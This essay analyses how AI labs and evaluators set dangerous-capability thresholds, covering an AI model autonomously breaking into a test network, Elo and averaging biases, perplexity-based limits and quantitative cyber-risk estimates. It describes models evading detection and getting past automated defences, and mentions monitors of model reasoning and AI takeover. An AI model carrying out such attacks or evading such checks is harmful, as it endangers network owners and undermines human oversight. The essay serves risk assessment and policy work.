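Thresholds are often worded in terms of uplift for biological weapons, where a person's lack of skill is a major obstacle, and in terms of tasks for AI research, where there is no opponent. Only OpenAI's cyber thresholds mention the target's defences, but they don't require defenders who respond, so a network with strong security controls and nobody actively defending it can count as hardened.

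That one word can change the date of a decision. If Critical had covered an attack on any company network, Claude Mythos Preview would have met the definition in April 2026, when it completed AISI's weakly defended range. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not determine until August that one of its own models, the forthcoming Astra, might have reached the threshold. That four-month gap is long because the length of task that models can finish doubles in less time.

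When the wording was new, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and objected to the word "automating", because an AI might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. It also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. About 16 months later, OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model had reached that threshold.

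A developer can also act before a model crosses a threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's scores on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. The test had no defenders, but the rise in scores was enough to show that the company might soon need better safeguards.

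Anthropic now relies less on fixed capability levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy tied each level to a set of safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a long section on Risk Reports and puts its notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. These reports can consider attackers, safeguards and defenders as well as capability, but they depend more on their writers' judgement.

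### Why AISI supports the "Critical" rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber capability when it launched the model in November 2026. AISI tested the model on Zero Energy, its hardened network, with nobody defending it, and said the results support the rating.

A model needs to meet only one of the two alternatives in OpenAI's definition. Zero Energy is relevant to the alternative about new attacks, because the model devised its own attack and carried it out without human help.

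The match is only partial. The definition refers to "targets", but this was a single network with a setup error that helped the attacker. The goal was also narrow. Zorz explains that the model had to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to take control. It did not have to steal research or damage anything without being noticed.

Zero Energy provides much less evidence about the other alternative, which requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many real systems. FrontierCyber, a test by the company Irregular, is closer to that, with challenges on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two Astra models, solved 39% of the Hard challenges but none of the Elite ones. That result doesn't contradict the rating, because meeting either alternative is enough to satisfy the definition.

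The rating also rests on a cautious standard of proof. OpenAI concluded in August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, which is weaker than showing that they exist. Tests without defenders suit this standard because if a well-equipped model with a generous budget can't break into an undefended network, it is unlikely to break into the same network with defenders. But if it does break in, the tester doesn't know how defenders would have changed the result.

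GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every run on Zero Energy. A guarded version of that network would be harder to beat, so Sol's failures are better evidence that Sol could not beat one than GPT-6.2 Astra's successes are that Astra could.

### How three assessors would read the same result

Suppose three assessors receive the Zero Energy results, each holding one of the main views about what capability means.

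An assessor who measures capability by useful work would see that GPT-6.2 Astra finished a difficult job to a clear standard in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Constantin reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This assessor would accept the Critical rating and require strong safeguards, because anyone who got round them would have the skill at that price. The assessor would still want to know how long a skilled person would take to do the same job, so that the result could be placed on a time-horizon scale.

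An assessor who thinks capability means prevailing over opponents would not conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra could beat a professional security team. Nobody was defending the network, and in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evading detection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the low price would worry the assessor, since $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 median runs. The assessor would keep the safeguards and ask for another test as soon as possible, on the same network but with a response team using its own AI.

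The third assessor, who looks at the balance between attackers and defenders, would first ask what the model adds to what attackers can already do. AISI switched the safeguards off, so its results don't show what a criminal could do with the public version. It also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. In the autumn's attacks, criminals succeeded by exploiting familiar weaknesses with cheaper tools.

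This assessor might therefore think the model added only modest risk for now, provided the safeguards held, but would see the longer-term risk as more serious. If open models trail GPT-6.2 Astra by seven months, about as far as they trailed the leaders on AISI's earlier range, anyone could have a comparable model by around June 2027. The assessor would spend those months helping hospitals and water companies repair their systems, and would want trusted defenders to have the model now.

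All three would keep the safeguards for now, but they would respond differently to new evidence. If a response team stopped the model in every run, the second assessor would become much less worried about guarded networks, while the first would point out that the model's skill had not changed. The third would ask how many organisations had a team that good. If an open model solved Zero Energy tomorrow, the third assessor would have to revise the plan the most, because there would be no time left to prepare.

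The published thresholds would also divide them. The result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, but it can't show whether a model has crossed Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which depends on how much harm people would do with the model's help. Under the EU code's wording, a model that can carry out a whole attack has plainly lowered the skill an attacker needs, but how far it has lowered the barrier in practice depends on how hard it is to get the model without safeguards.

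### Which way each measure errs

None of the measures is wrong in the same direction everywhere. The four main biases depend on conditions that an assessor can check.

| Bias | When it applies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without defenders overstate the threat to well-guarded targets. | Defenders notice an attack in time, and the attacker can't simply move on to another target. | Some: AI defenders cut attackers' success by 0–55% in one group's tests. Nobody has published a test of the strongest models against an expert team. |
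| Average task scores understate rare dangerous skills. | Few tasks require the skill, and an attacker can choose a plan that relies on it. | Good evidence that averages hide such skills, but little on whether this has misled a developer. |
| Fixed opponents overstate a lasting advantage. | Opponents can study the system and adapt, while the system stays the same. | Strong in Go. For hacking and politics it is mostly an argument. |
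| Weak opponents hide how a system would do against strong ones. | The system wins or loses nearly every time. | Strong: GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed AISI's weakly defended range and failed every run on Zero Energy. |

An average score over a large question set can hide a big change in one skill. If a model went from answering none of the 31 hacking questions in Prandi and colleagues' collection correctly to answering all of them correctly, its overall score would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points.

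Irregular's results illustrate the problem within hacking itself. The table gives the success rates on FrontierCyber, with a simple average of the four levels.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% | 33% |

The average nearly tripled although neither model solved an Elite challenge. A hypothetical model that matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the first three levels and solved a quarter of the Elite challenges would average about 18%, far below GPT-6 Astra, but would be the only one of the three to solve any of the hardest challenges. An assessor should therefore read the levels separately. The levels are still an imperfect guide to difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

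The Elo formula shows why results against weak opponents reveal little about the gap between two strong systems. Suppose system A is 800 points stronger than a test opponent and system B is 1,200 points stronger. A should win 99% of the time and B 99.9%. A would win all 12 of 12 attempts 89% of the time and B 99% of the time, so both would usually get a perfect score. Against an opponent 800 points stronger than the first, A would win half the time and B about 91%. The two Astra models may be in this position on Zero Energy.

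The argument about fixed opponents is easy to test in hacking. AISI could repair the setup error, close the routes the models found, and run the same models again. If they failed, their advantage over that network would have lasted only until its defenders learned from the attack. If they found new routes each time, the advantage would look more durable. Models do adapt to some obstacles, and they got past automated defences in AgentCyberRange, so an assessor shouldn't assume that only defenders learn.

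Two of these biases can distort the same test in opposite directions. An easy range with no defenders overstates the threat to a bank with a good security team. It also understates the strongest model's lead over the next one, because both reach the top score. No single correction, such as halving every score, could fix both.

### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", a measure that uses neither tasks nor contests. Labs would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

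OpenAI's preferred yardstick is perplexity, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. A language model first learns by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. To measure its perplexity, a tester gives it text it has never seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = − average of log(probability assigned to the correct token)

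OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own unpublished code, and a lower figure means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point when models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, those figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47% for the correct token.

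Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from better prediction, and that later methods mainly make use of it. He expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better, for example with a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

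Perplexity has an advantage over task measures because it should improve along with skills that nobody has foreseen, whereas someone has to think of a dangerous skill before writing a test for it. However, perplexity does not show what the unforeseen skills are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

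Developers might have little time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the change in slope is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of test text.

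Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. One, according to The Rupture Brief, is that the companies' scores aren't comparable because each company tests on its own code. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that Kaplan also thinks perplexity correlates poorly with a model's full range of abilities and that developers could game it. Anthropic would rather compare several measures at once.

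A shared test text wouldn't make the scores comparable by itself, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 76. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.76. If the other divides it into 130, its log-perplexity is 0.58, and it would seem to have passed Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but someone would still have to keep the shared text secret from every developer.

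Kaplan's more serious objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Afterwards, developers use reinforcement learning to turn a predictor into a system that can reason and act. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal capability index GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Kaplan expects that if developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which Anthropic says "may be a more dangerous path".

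OpenAI's record supports Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of the tasks that leading models could finish grew about 26-fold in that time. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that growth.

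Perplexity is also an average, so it too can hide a rare skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to code for breaking into systems, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5. Its overall log-perplexity falls by only 0.00025, about as much as OpenAI's models now improve in 14 hours of ordinary progress.

Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections count against relying on perplexity alone. It looks more useful as an alarm. If a new model's perplexity fell unexpectedly far, its developer could run a full set of dangerous-capability tests before training it further. Perplexity is less suited to Altman and Brockman's aim, because a limit on AI relative to people must account for what people can do with their own AI tools, and perplexity measures only the model.

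Verification would be a problem with any of these measures. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays includes outside checks, while Kaplan suggests evaluators who work inside the companies. If a company reported its own score on its own secret text, its rivals would have to trust that the score was accurate.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Each of these thresholds turns a measurement into a yes or no. Some researchers prefer to estimate how much harm a model is likely to add. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the paper that sorted cyber evaluations into categories, proposes using Bayesian networks to do this. These are diagrams of linked causes in which each link has a probability, so new evidence about one cause changes the estimate for everything that depends on it.

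Google DeepMind's wording already requires an estimate of this kind, because a test score does not measure "additional expected harm". The EU code also requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, although they may use words instead of numbers.

A simple model for criminal hacking would be:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts each × chance of success × loss per success

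The figures below are invented. Each range is meant to cover 90% of what an assessor thinks plausible.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get the model without safeguards | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attempts each makes in a year | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $1 million | $5 million |

The middle values give a loss of $100 million a year. The model's first benefit is that assessors can see where they disagree. An assessor impressed by Zero Energy and one impressed by the attacks of autumn 2026 might agree about the chance of success but assume very different numbers of attackers, which a "Critical" rating alone would not reveal.

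It also lets a company or government compare the costs of safety measures without settling how large the danger is. If better monitoring halves the number of attackers who can misuse the model, and better defences halve their chance of success, each measure halves the loss and the two together cut it by three quarters. This holds whatever the true total loss is, as long as the factors are independent.

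Critics object that such estimates are too uncertain to guide decisions, and they have a strong case. The estimated yearly loss ranges from $100,000 with all four guesses at their low values to $100 billion with all four at their high values. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but even if their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total is still about $3 million to $3.4 billion.

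Even a perfect capability test would leave this range wide. If a test with realistic defenders established that the chance of success was exactly 5%, the range would still run from about $4 million to $2.3 billion, because the other three factors would be as uncertain as before. To narrow it further, an assessor would need evidence about how many criminals can get the model, which has to come from investigators and from companies' records of misuse.

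Rare, very bad cases also raise the average loss far above the middle estimate. In this example, the middle estimate is $100 million and the average is about $1 billion. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the loss would look wasteful by the middle estimate, which implies a saving of $50 million, but well worth buying by the average, which implies $500 million. The average is the right figure for someone who wants to reduce expected losses, but it depends mostly on the extreme cases, for which there is the least evidence.

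For a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an AI takeover, even the ranges would be guesses. A number might then give false confidence, or let a company present a release it wanted for commercial reasons as the result of a calculation.

Supporters of quantitative modelling can reply that yes-or-no thresholds also depend on these guesses. When OpenAI decided that a model able to attack hardened targets needs safeguards during development, it was implicitly judging how likely and serious the resulting harm would be. Writing the guesses down at least lets others challenge them. This reply works better for cybercrime, where modellers can use last year's losses to correct this year's estimates, than for a takeover, where no such record exists.

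For now, a developer can use a capability threshold to decide when it needs a full estimate, and then publish the range and the assumptions behind it. Outsiders should check those assumptions, because the developer benefits from a low figure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it the power to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.
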